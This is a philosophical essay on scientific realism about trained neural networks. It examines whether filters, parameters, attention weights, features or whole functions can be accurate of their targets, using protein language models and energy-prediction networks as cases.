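# Scientific realism about machine learning models: whether their learned internal structures can be true of the world

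## What scientific realism claims, and what a trained network contains

Scientific realism is the view that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it, that scientific theories make literal claims about that world, and that successful theories are approximately true, even about things nobody can see. Philosophers developed this view to apply to written theories, such as statements and equations about atoms, genes or gravity. Scientists now also use trained neural networks to forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins. These are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which a computer has adjusted until the program predicts well. Training produces these numbers but no written theory. It is therefore unclear whether anything inside such a network can be true of the world, or accurate about it, in the way a realist thinks atomic theory is, or whether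 the numbers are only useful.

As Culcu (2025) remarked in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, many people who build networks are unsure what it would mean for a convolutional filter or a matrix of attention weights (working parts of two common kinds of network) to be "true" in a metaphysical sense.

The remark comes from the discussion of a small literature study. Culcu wanted to know which philosophical positions machine learning researchers implicitly take when they write about what networks represent. A search of four databases for papers from 2005 to 2025 produced 27 candidates, which Culcu cut to ten and then to five. Culcu then applied a decision tree with three questions: whether the paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right or only as nodes in a web of relations; whether it describes structure as uncovered or as imposed by design and training; and, if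 uncovered, whether that structure is an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealism, the position that structures are human constructs which people impose on experience to organise and predict it, and two as other forms of structuralism. None fit structural realism, the position that the structures exist in nature and science discovers them.

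Culcu concludes that the field has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic outlook, but five papers cannot support that conclusion. Even if 45 percent of all the relevant papers were realist, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty. Culcu also chose the papers partly because a single researcher could follow them without specialist knowledge, rather than at random, and no second coder checked the classifications. Three of the five papers are general discussions of interpretability or explainability. The one classification that Culcu explains at length, of an essay by Zachary Lipton, relies on a passage about why people want explanations of models. An author could sincerely hold the view in that passage and still think that a network had found something real.

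So the study is poor evidence of what researchers believe. But the remark about filters does not depend on the count, and it deserves an answer. Answering it requires being clear about what realists claim and what in a network their claim could describe.

### Three theses and their opponents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the view into three commitments. The metaphysical thesis is that the world scientists investigate exists independently of minds. The semantic thesis is that scientific claims mean what they appear to mean, so a sentence that mentions protons is about protons and is either true or false. The epistemic thesis is that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including its unobservable parts.

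"Unobservable" here refers only to what people cannot perceive with their unaided senses, even in favourable conditions. Planets are observable, but proteins and protons are not. A weather network predicts mostly observable things, such as rain, while a protein network predicts something no one has seen without instruments.

Realists usually restrict the epistemic thesis to mature theories that were not contrived to fit known facts, and many also require that the theory has successfully predicted something new. They claim only that such theories are approximately true, since they accept that most good theories are, strictly speaking, false.

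Opponents of realism differ over which thesis they reject. A cloud chamber is a vessel of vapour in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle. A physicist might point to a white streak in one and say, "An electron has just passed through." A realist takes this sentence literally and thinks there is good reason to believe it. The logical empiricists of the early twentieth century, who held the traditional form of instrumentalism, denied the semantic thesis. For them, "electron" had no meaning apart from its connection to observation, and might simply mean the white streak. A constructive empiricist agrees with the realist that the sentence is about an electron and is true or false, but rejects the epistemic thesis. On this view, one can accept the physics without believing anything beyond its claims about streaks and other observable things.

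Instrumentalism today covers more views than its traditional form did. Instrumentalists treat theories or models as tools for prediction and control, and hold that the success of these tools gives no reason to believe what they seem to imply about hidden reality. According to the reference entry *Instrumentalism*, a person can do this either by using a theory to the full without believing its apparent claims or by denying that it makes such claims at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that Cardinal Bellarmine already treated Copernicus's sun-centred system as a useful instrument, while Galileo insisted that the planets really do orbit the sun.

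Bas van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives his definition, which is that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things and events are true. Believing this goes beyond the recorded evidence, because it covers all actual observable events, including those that nobody will ever record. In van Fraassen's sense of "observe", a biologist using a microscope observes an image, not a cell. Because the view is an account of what science aims at, a constructive empiricist may still believe in electrons, though science does not require that belief.

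Drayson points out in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories* that most realists and antirealists now accept the semantic thesis and argue about the epistemic one. The semantic thesis is harder to accept for networks. A theory is stated in sentences, so we can ask whether they are true, but a network is a set of numbers, and nobody has yet explained which claims, if any, those numbers express. The practitioners in Culcu's remark are stuck on this question, which comes before any question about evidence.

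### The argument from discarded theories

Realists' best-known argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The main argument against realism is historical. Larry Laudan's 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* lists theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing: the phlogiston theory in chemistry, the caloric theory of heat, and the theory of the optical ether.

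Laudan's best case is the ether, which nineteenth-century physicists took to be the medium in which light waves travel. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied, surprisingly, that a bright spot should appear in the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it. But there is no ether. Laudan reasoned that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing, so Fresnel's theory succeeded without being approximately true. Success is therefore a doubtful sign of approximate truth. He guessed that for every successful theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. He added cases in which the terms refer but the theory is still badly wrong, such as geology before 1960, when geologists described real continents but denied that they move sideways.

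If this argument is an induction from past failures to present ones, it is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that nobody has settled how to count theories or judge their success, which makes the ratio hard to establish. The induction also treats the evidence for current theories as irrelevant, as if modern medicine were no better supported than the theory of the four humours. The argument is a stronger objection to realism on a more modest reading, in which a few clear cases of success without approximate truth are enough to undercut the inference from success to truth, whatever the ratio.

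Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos have replied that the parts of a theory that produced its successes tend to survive, and that the parts scientists later discarded didn't contribute to those successes. For example, Fresnel's equations relating the amplitudes of incident and reflected light reappear in Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, without Fresnel's account of what light is. Kyle Stanford objects that realists use present theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which were responsible for its success, so the two lists are bound to agree. Psillos answers that one can first identify the sources of a theory's success from its own derivations, and then check what survived.

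Psillos's answer seems right within its limits, but it depends heavily on being able to separate a theory into its parts. A historian can do this with Fresnel's theory because he left a derivation that can be followed step by step. A trained network performs a computation but provides no derivation in words.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units, or nodes. The first layer receives the input, for instance pressure and temperature readings from a set of weather stations. The last layer gives the output, for instance tomorrow's rainfall, and the layers in between are hidden layers. Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026), in *PRAISE*, a guide for scientists who do not program, describe what a single node does. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one more number, the bias, and passes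 the sum through a nonlinear function. In symbols, a node with inputs x₁ to xₙ has the output

a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice of σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Give such a node the weights 2 and −1 and the bias 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 1 then produce 5.5, while inputs of 1 and 3 produce −0.5, which σ turns into 0.

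The weights and biases are parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The outputs 5.5 and 0 are activations, which the network computes for one input. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) counts the input values as the first layer's activations, from which the network computes those of each later layer in turn. A claim about what is "in" a network can therefore refer to its fixed parameters or to activations that last only for one calculation.

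Designers choose the number of layers, the number of nodes and the function σ in advance. Training sets the parameters. It usually starts with more or less random values and a collection of examples with known answers. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, and a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, often as the average of the squared differences. The computer then uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process with the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and training often takes many epochs.

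A network can lower its loss by fitting chance patterns in its training examples, which doesn't help it predict new ones. Researchers guard against this by setting some data aside. Achterweust and colleagues mention using 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing, or 64 percent for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Researchers use the validation set to decide when to stop training. If the loss keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on the validation data, the network has begun to overfit. They never use the test set to adjust the parameters. Claims that a network predicts well usually rest on its test score, which is weak evidence if the test set contains near-copies of training examples.

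The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs and the correct answers. When a network is trained to predict rainfall, for example, no term in the loss compares how the network calculates its prediction with how the atmosphere produces rain.

*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two designs that matter most for what follows. A convolutional network applies filters, small grids of parameters, across an image or other grid of data to pick out local patterns. Its successive layers can recognise patterns ranging from simple edges to complex structures. A transformer processes a whole sequence, such as a sentence or the chain of amino acids in a protein, in parallel. It computes attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, so distant parts of the input can affect one another directly.

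### Realism about the internals and realism about the target

A researcher who reports finding a structure in a trained network may be claiming that the structure is present in the network and contributes to how it works. This is realism about the internals. Realism about the target is the different claim that a structure in the network matches something in the target, the part of the world that the network serves to predict. The word "representation" makes the two claims easy to confuse. Machine learning researchers generally use it for internal encodings that help a network learn, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) observes that they do so without a full account of what fixes the content of those encodings.

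Realism about a network's internals can hold even when realism about its target fails, as an imaginary tide predictor shows. The network receives the date, the time and recent readings from a harbour gauge, and it forecasts the water level well. Researchers report that it copies the level from 24 hours and 50 minutes earlier, roughly the time the moon takes to return to the same place in the sky, and makes a small correction. When they disable the part that does the copying, the forecasts become much worse. If the researchers are right, the network really contains the copying mechanism. But the pull of the moon and the sun moves the water, and nothing in the sea copies an earlier level, so the mechanism does not describe how tides work.

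Suppose instead that the researchers were wrong. A flaw in their method made the network appear to copy, when it actually calculates the positions of the moon and the sun and combines their pulls. Realism about the internals is then false of the reported mechanism, because the network doesn't contain it. But the network does contain an undescribed structure that matches what moves the sea. The forecasts could be equally good in both cases.

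The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test a claim about the internals on the network itself, by disabling parts of it and running it again. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of research that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires the entities in such explanations to be real, as far as anyone can tell. This is realism about the internals, and an explanation could meet the requirement even if the network's internals matched nothing in the sea.

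Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no amount of such work adds up to realism about the target. They write f for the phenomenon, h\* for the network that approximates it and g\* for an explanation of the network, which gives a chain:

f ← h\* ← g\*

Reliability concerns the link between h\* and f, and scientists check it by comparing predictions with outcomes. Faithfulness concerns the link between g\* and h\*, and depends on the network alone. Neither check uses the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal or mechanistic organisation, so even perfect results on both would not show what that structure is. A complete and correct account of the copying mechanism in a flawless tide predictor would still be an account of the predictor. Oh and Jin hold that to draw conclusions about the sea, a scientist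 also needs something else, such as independent theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

The argument is hard to fault as a point of logic. Accurate tracking does not require shared structure, but it may still be evidence of it. A realist who uses the no-miracles argument needs only the weaker claim that success makes shared structure likely. Oh and Jin would count that claim among the premises that have to come from outside the chain, so a realist about the target must still argue for it.

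## Which parts of a network could be true or accurate

A realist has to say which part of a network shares structure with the target before arguing that the network's success makes shared structure likely. That part might be a single parameter, a filter, an attention weight, a feature, or the network's whole function from inputs to outputs. The filter is a good place to start because a reader can check everything it does by hand.

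### A filter for vertical edges

This small filter responds to vertical edges in an image:

```
-1  0  1
-2  0  2
-1  0  1
```

The network lays the filter over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the number in the same place, and adds up the nine products. If the right column of the patch has brightness 1 and the other six pixels have brightness 0, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. On a patch of uniform brightness the sum is 0, because the filter's numbers add up to 0. The network moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

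The output of 4, at one position in one image, is a better candidate for the claim "There is a vertical edge here" than the filter is, because the filter is the same for every image and doesn't refer to a particular place. The filter can be good or bad at finding edges without being true or false. Similarly, a thermometer's reading can be wrong about the temperature of a room, but the marks on its scale are not about any particular room.

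It is also unclear what the output would mean, because the filter's arithmetic does not favour one interpretation over another. The filter gives the middle column no weight and compares the right column with the left, so a smooth ramp with columns of 0, 0.5 and 1 also gives 4. So does a dark patch with one pixel of brightness 2 in the middle of the right column. An output of 4 is false of both patches if it means "vertical edge", but true of both if it means "brighter on the right than on the left".

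The design of a convolutional network might fit the world even if no single filter describes it. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that such networks recognise objects well because their built-in assumptions suit the structure of the physical world. For example, using one filter at every position suits a world in which the same kinds of edge appear throughout an image. Without suitable assumptions, learning would be infeasible. A greyscale photograph of 1,434 by 1,076 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, is one of 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible images, and no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The networks' success is therefore a good reason to think that their design suits the images. But engineers chose the design before training, so the network did not learn it, and a design can suit the world without describing it.

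### Why single parameters are poor candidates

The node in the earlier example had weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and it turned inputs of 3 and 1 into 5.5. Its nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If a node in the next layer multiplies this output by 3, it receives 16.5. Multiplying the first node's weights and bias by 10, to 20, −10 and 5, raises its output to 55. If the outgoing weight is also divided by 10, from 3 to 0.3, the next node still receives 16.5.

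The same thing happens for every input and every positive multiplier c, because ReLU leaves positive scaling alone:

max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z).

An engineer could therefore change a thousand scales in a network with a thousand such nodes without affecting any output. Swapping two nodes in a layer, along with all their connections, would also leave the outputs unchanged. So asking whether the weight of 2 is true of the weather is like asking whether 20 is the right temperature without saying whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

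Rescaling a node's incoming weights does not change the ratios between them. The edge filter multiplied by ten is still an edge filter, so the pattern of nine numbers is a better candidate for accuracy than any one of them. Each number still matters, given all the others, as a letter matters to a word, but it is the whole pattern that might be accurate.

Attention has a similar freedom. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in a sequence, and these lists form the rows of a matrix X. An attention head is one of many units that work on the sequence in parallel. It has three learned projection matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn X into queries, keys and values:

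Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, write the rest of the calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√n) · V,

where n is the number of entries in each query. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these are the attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at a position is the average of the values, using that position's weights.

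The entries of the projection matrices are parameters, while the attention weights, despite their name, are activations.

The scores depend on the projection matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M^(−T), where M^(−T) is the transposed inverse of M. Then

(W_Q M)(W_K M^(−T))ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

and every score stays the same. In the simplest case, an engineer doubles every entry of W_Q and halves every entry of W_K. Some transformers rotate queries and keys according to their position, which restricts the choice of M, but doubling and halving still works. An individual entry of W_Q is therefore as poor a candidate as the weight of 2, while the product W_Q W_Kᵀ remains in the running.

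### Attention weights and explanation

These changes to the parameters don't affect the attention weights, but different attention weights can give a head the same output. Suppose three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. Brunner, Liu and colleagues showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020) that many different sets of weights give a head the same output when a sequence is long enough to have many more positions than each value vector has entries.

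Nobody can therefore work out the weights from the output alone, but there is still a fact about what they are. The network computes one particular set of weights, which a researcher can look up, so "this weight was 0.8" can be true of the internals. The example undermines the inference from "this weight was large" to "the output depended on this position", since a quite different set of weights would have produced the same output.

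Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that they could often substitute very different attention weights in text classifiers with almost no change in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the rest of the network produces the weights and is trained together with them, so finding alternative weights for a single input does not show that a trained network could have used them across all inputs. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation.

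Researchers now tend to treat attention as a source of clues that need testing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't match meaningful roles neatly, and that interpretability researchers increasingly look for parts that span many of these components.

### Features and the whole function

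A feature is usually spread across many nodes. A layer's activations for an input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each node. A direction in this space can combine many nodes, and researchers often find that inputs that share a property, such as positive sentiment, lie further along one direction than other inputs do.

The word "feature" can refer either to the direction or to the property. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the two with the philosophy of mind's distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is whatever in the network does the representing, here the direction or the activity along it. The content is what it represents, here positive sentiment. A claim that the vehicle exists and affects the output belongs to realism about the internals. The question of accuracy arises only when the vehicle has a content and the network uses it on a particular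 input. For example, high activity along the "positive sentiment" direction would be a mistake if the input were a hostile review.

There may also be more than one good way to divide a network into vehicles. Methods for finding features produce finer or coarser sets depending on the researcher's settings, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct division exists. They compare this to biology, where organs, cells and molecules all belong to good explanations. A realist can accept this with little concession, since describing a body in terms of organs does not make its cells less real.

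The whole function from inputs to outputs survives every change described so far, because each of them leaves the outputs alone. It can also be right or wrong in a clear sense. A network that maps amino acid chains to shapes is right about a protein if the protein has that shape. But this makes the function too easy a candidate for most purposes. It is just all of the network's predictions taken together, so calling it accurate amounts to saying that the network predicts well, which an instrumentalist about its hidden parts can happily accept. (A constructive empiricist would hesitate over proteins, whose shapes nobody can observe in van Fraassen's sense.)

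The candidates that could support a more interesting realism are patterns of parameters that rescaling leaves unchanged, the activations for a given input, directions in activation space, and relations among these, none of which is a sentence.

### Accuracy in place of truth

One proposal is to assess the parts of a network for accuracy rather than truth. On this view, truth is a special case of faithful representation, and things other than propositions can also represent the world faithfully. A map, for example, can correctly show the course and length of the Nile. Its accuracy conditions are the ways the land would have to be for the map, read in a certain way, to be correct. Drayson similarly distinguishes models, which misrepresent by being inaccurate, from theories, which misrepresent by being false.

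Accuracy comes in degrees, which suits realists, who claim only that theories are approximately true. It also depends on the target. A pendulum with friction and a regular push is a more accurate model of a grandfather clock than a simple frictionless pendulum. But if the target is only how length and gravity affect the swing, the simple pendulum does well, because it correctly implies that longer pendulums swing more slowly and that stronger gravity makes them swing faster. Someone who mistook its target would judge it too harshly, and the same could happen with part of a network.

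The main objection to this proposal is that nobody can judge how accurate a representation is without knowing what it represents. A coffee stain shaped like Lake Victoria is not an accurate map of the lake, because it isn't a map of anything. A mapmaker gives a map a title, a scale and a key, but training gives a network nothing similar. Under the proposal, we no longer need to find sentences in a network, but we still need to find out what its parts represent.

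Its defenders respond by borrowing from philosophers of mind, who have long tried to explain how brain states can be about things without anyone having assigned them a meaning. The defenders think these explanations also apply to networks. Some other philosophers hold that scientific representation also requires a person who uses it, but the three kinds of theory below try to explain representation without one.

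### Three theories of content applied to the filter

Causal theories hold, roughly, that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Vertical edges reliably cause high outputs from the edge filter, so a high output represents a vertical edge. But ramps and bright dots cause high outputs too. If the output represented everything that causes it, it would mean "edge or ramp or dot", and it could never be wrong. Poldrack describes the same difficulty in neuroscience. A brain region that responds strongly to a scene on a computer screen might detect scenes, images on screens or simple edges. Researchers try to narrow the options by varying what people see, but sometimes they still disagree. For example, one region responds strongly to faces, but it also responds when car experts look at cars and bird-watchers look at birds, so its function may be expert recognition. The filter's response,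 unlike the brain region's, is fully known. Its output is high exactly when the weighted sum of the right column exceeds that of the left by enough, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether the output represents edges.

According to structural theories, a set of states represents a set of things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. For example, if the contrast of an edge doubles, the edge filter's output doubles from 4 to 8, and neighbouring outputs correspond to neighbouring places in the image. Such correspondences are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between some asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence.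 Later processing has to respond to the relations among the states, and success at the system's task has to depend on how well those relations match the things represented. The edge filter would meet this requirement if a later layer compared its outputs across positions to trace an outline, and if the network recognised objects less well when the outputs no longer tracked contrast.

Researchers can test part of this requirement by experiment. Williams cites work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models answer questions about capital cities. They found that adding a certain vector to a model's activations pushed its answer from a country to its capital, such as from Poland to Warsaw or from China to Beijing. This suggests that the model's processing responds to the relation between the two activations. But the intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and even a perfect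 result would not show whether the relation stands for something about countries or only about words.

According to functional theories, a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, and its history determines what that is. A frog snaps at small black flying things. The habit survived because those things were usually food, so the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. In a network, training takes the place of evolution. Suppose that training kept the edge filter because steps in brightness usually mark the outline of an animal, which helped the network tell cats from dogs. A high output then represents an outline, and it is wrong when a shadow causes it. In a network that reads barcodes, a high output from a filter with the same nine numbers would represent the edge of a printed bar.

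A functional theory gives definite answers only if the task has a definite description. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word of ordinary text. According to Williams, a language model's initial training rewards likely words, regardless of which city is actually the capital.

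### Contact or co-evolution in protein language models

The theories matter in practice for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as other language models learn from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a shape. Folding can bring together two residues that are far apart in the chain, and researchers usually count them as in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms of each other. When a mutation changes one of two touching residues, the protein may keep its shape only if the other changes too, so the two positions tend to vary together across related proteins, a pattern called co-evolution. Biologists have long used this pattern to predict contacts. They line up related sequences and fit a statistical model, such as a Potts model, that estimates how strongly each pair of positions is linked.

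A protein language model learns to predict hidden residues in a sequence from the others, without training on any protein structures. Rao and colleagues nevertheless found contacts in the attention weights of ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters. They used a simple regression, fitted on 20 proteins of known structure, to combine the weights of its attention heads, and tested the result on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein with L residues, they took the L highest-scoring pairs among those at least 24 places apart in the chain. On average, 41.1 percent of these were real contacts, compared with 39.3 percent for Gremlin, a standard Potts method.

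The regression could not have learned much about proteins from 20 examples. Fitting it on a single protein still gave 39.2 percent, and averaging the ten heads it ranked highest gave 38.5. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) confirmed that a few heads carry most of the signal in several newer models. But precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points on recent proteins that did not resemble the training data. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data had improved earlier results, since the recent proteins may also have been harder.

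Attention weights correspond to contacts, at least for familiar proteins, but they may not represent contacts. They also correspond to co-evolution, and may match contacts only because co-evolution does. Williams describes the same problem with colours. Activations for colour words match the similarities among colours, but perhaps only because people's use of colour words matches them too.

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) examines what these models have learned by using 18 isoforms, shortened versions of proteins that each lack a piece of a folded region. One isoform of myoglobin is missing two helices, which leaves water-repelling residues exposed, so it probably does not fold normally. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on the later language model ESM-2, still gave it nearly the same shape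 as the matching part of the full protein, with a typical difference of 0.81 ångströms. A network that had learned the physics of folding should not do this. AlphaFold2, which was trained on known structures, made the same apparent mistake. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured the isoforms' real shapes.

Zhang and colleagues also hid most of a protein from ESM-2, leaving two segments of 11 residues each, and then gradually uncovered more of the sequence. Uncovering the residues next to the segments restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as uncovering residues at random. The change was often abrupt. In one starch-binding protein, the model did not predict a contact between two helices with 13 extra residues on each side, but predicted it fully with 14. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 looks up stored statistics about pairs of short sequence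 patterns, or motifs. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues also give motifs a central role, but as triggers for recognising a larger region of the protein.

A newer experiment complicates the idea that the content is co-evolution. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) renamed the amino acids consistently across all the sequences of a family, so that every alanine might become a lysine, for example. Renaming does not change which positions vary together, and they proved that standard Potts methods must return the same contacts. But ESM-2 kept only 1.5 percent of its original predictions, averaged over nine proteins, after a random renaming of all 20 amino acids. It kept 65.5 percent when the renaming stayed within groups of chemically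 similar amino acids, though for one protein it kept only about 7 percent. Under random renaming, the largest model tested (3 billion parameters) did no better than the smallest (8 million).

Renamed sequences look like no natural protein, but Batra and Keluskar argue that this unfamiliarity cannot fully explain why the network fails on them. They measured unfamiliarity by the improbability ESM-2 assigned to each sequence. This stopped rising once they had renamed about six amino acids, but the share of surviving contacts kept falling, from 35 percent to 1.5 percent. They conclude that accurate contact predictions do not prove that a model computes contacts through co-evolution.

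That conclusion is fair, but the experiment does not rule out co-evolution as the content. ESM-2 receives one sequence at a time, so it cannot measure how positions vary across a family. During training, it must have stored whatever it learned about this variation in terms of the usual amino acids. If someone swapped all the letters of French, a French dictionary would be useless for reading the new texts, but it would still be a dictionary of French. The failure of MSA Transformer is stronger evidence for the conclusion, because that model receives the whole aligned family, as a Potts model does, and it kept only 14.7 percent of its contacts.

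The experiment does not rule out spatial contact either. Random renaming puts charged residues where water-repelling ones used to be, and a real protein with the new sequence would probably not fold into the old shape, so a network that modeled folding perfectly should also change its predictions.

Theories of content do more to settle whether the models represent contact or co-evolution. A causal theory can't easily separate the two, because contacts cause co-evolution and both helped produce the training data. The structural theory, which requires that the model exploit the correspondence, and the functional theory both tie content to the task, which is to predict hidden residues. Success at this depends directly on which residues tend to occur together, and on contacts only insofar as they affect that. Both theories therefore favour co-evolution, in the thin sense of statistical patterns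 among residues. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* distinguishes learning such patterns from working out how proteins are related by descent. The models also have no representation of the forces that drive folding, according to *AI for Biologists* (2026), although they group amino acids by charge and by how strongly they repel water without being given either property.

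A realist might object that the frog's state represents food even though a black dot triggers it, and that ESM-2's activations could likewise represent contact because contact explains why residues vary together. But snapping at a black dot helped a frog only if the dot was food, whereas a correct guess at a hidden residue lowered ESM-2's training loss whether or not any residues touched. The comparison works better for ESMFold, which adds to ESM-2 a structure-predicting part trained on known protein shapes. ESMFold's success does depend on which residues touch, so the same activations might represent co-evolution in ESM-2 and contact in ESMFold.

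What counts as an error also depends on which content we assign to the weights. Suppose ESM-2's attention weights link the same residues in the shortened myoglobin as in the full protein, as ESMFold's prediction suggests. If the weights represent contact, they are probably wrong, because the shortened chain may never bring those residues together. They may well be right if they represent co-evolution, since those positions can vary together across the myoglobin family however this fragment folds.

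## Whether a trained network represents its subject

A trained network can represent a protein accurately only if it represents the protein at all. If it represents nothing, a realist about the target cannot say that the network gets its target right, however well it predicts.

The theories of content in the last section concern what a state inside a network represents for the network's own later processing. Philosophers of science more often ask whether a whole network represents something for the people who use it. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, distinguishes being a scientific representation, as a traditional scientific model is, from having representations, as people and other animals do. A scale model of a bridge represents the bridge but has no representations of its own. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning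 Models*, thinks using the word "representation" for both has caused confusion, because scientists in other fields may mistake a network's internal encodings for depictions of something in the world.

### Reasoning about a target through a model

An engineer puts weight on a scale model of a bridge, sees which strut bends first, and concludes that the same strut of the real bridge is the weakest. This is surrogative inference, reaching conclusions about a target by reasoning about a model of it. Many philosophers think a model must represent its target to support such inferences, but they disagree about what representing involves. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* sorts their answers into substantive and deflationary accounts.

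On a substantive account, surrogative inference works because of a real relation between model and target, such as similarity, shared structure or denotation (one thing standing for another). On most of these accounts, users help set up the relation. In Michael Weisberg's version, for example, modellers specify which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target. The model's struts stand for steel struts, while its paint may stand for nothing.

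Deflationary accounts require no such relation. They tie representation to the practices people use to draw and justify inferences from a model. In Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's version, which Kieval discusses at length, a model represents a target if and only if it yields scientifically justified answers to questions about that target.

Two imaginary networks help to compare the views that follow. Chemists train both on the same molecules to predict a molecule's energy from the element and position of each atom. The generic network receives the positions as coordinates. The designers of the symmetric network know that turning or moving a molecule in empty space does not change its energy, so they give the network the distances between atoms instead of the coordinates.

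A water molecule lies in a plane, with its oxygen atom at (0, 0) and its hydrogen atoms at (0.96, 0) and (−0.24, 0.93), in ångströms. A quarter turn moves the hydrogen atoms to (0, 0.96) and (−0.93, −0.24). The generic network then receives different coordinates, and it gives the same answer only if it learned to do so in training. The symmetric network receives the same three distances between atoms as before, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.52, so its answer cannot change. Suppose that the generic network has learned to do this well, and that the two networks predict equally accurately on every molecule the chemists test.

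If either network outputs E for a molecule, the chemists can infer that the molecule's energy is about E. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference. The chemists accept the result without reasoning about any part of the model, whereas the engineer reasoned about one part, the strut.

### Boge on interpretation and opacity

Boge had argued in 2021 that researchers do not give the parts of a network the kind of meaning that they give the parts of an ordinary model. Physicists describe a fading oscillation with the equation

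X″ + γX′ + ω²X = 0.

γ describes friction if X is the position of a mass on a spring, and it has a different meaning if X is the concentration of a chemical. In a network, only the inputs and the output are interpreted in this way. The chemists decide that the inputs are atoms and the output is an energy, but they assign no meaning to the thousands of weights in between, and the network predicts just as well without one.

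He also regards models as tools that conscious agents use to learn about the world, and he doubts that networks are such agents. A network therefore contains no model unless researchers construct an interpretation of its insides. Otherwise, talk of a model is at best a metaphor for the fact that studying the network may lead researchers to new models of their own. On this view the two energy networks are nearly alike. Nothing that either network learned has a meaning, although the distances in the symmetric network do, because its designers gave them one. In 2024 Boge allowed that a network's function as a whole might represent aspects of the target, though only in a limited sense.

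Opacity makes it hard for researchers to supply the missing interpretation. He distinguishes two kinds. How-opacity is ignorance of how training turned the examples into this function. Large computer simulations are opaque in a similar way, since nobody can follow all their steps. What-opacity is ignorance of what the network learned, meaning which properties of the data its success depends on. He thinks simulations have no counterpart to this, because their programmers start from a description of the target.

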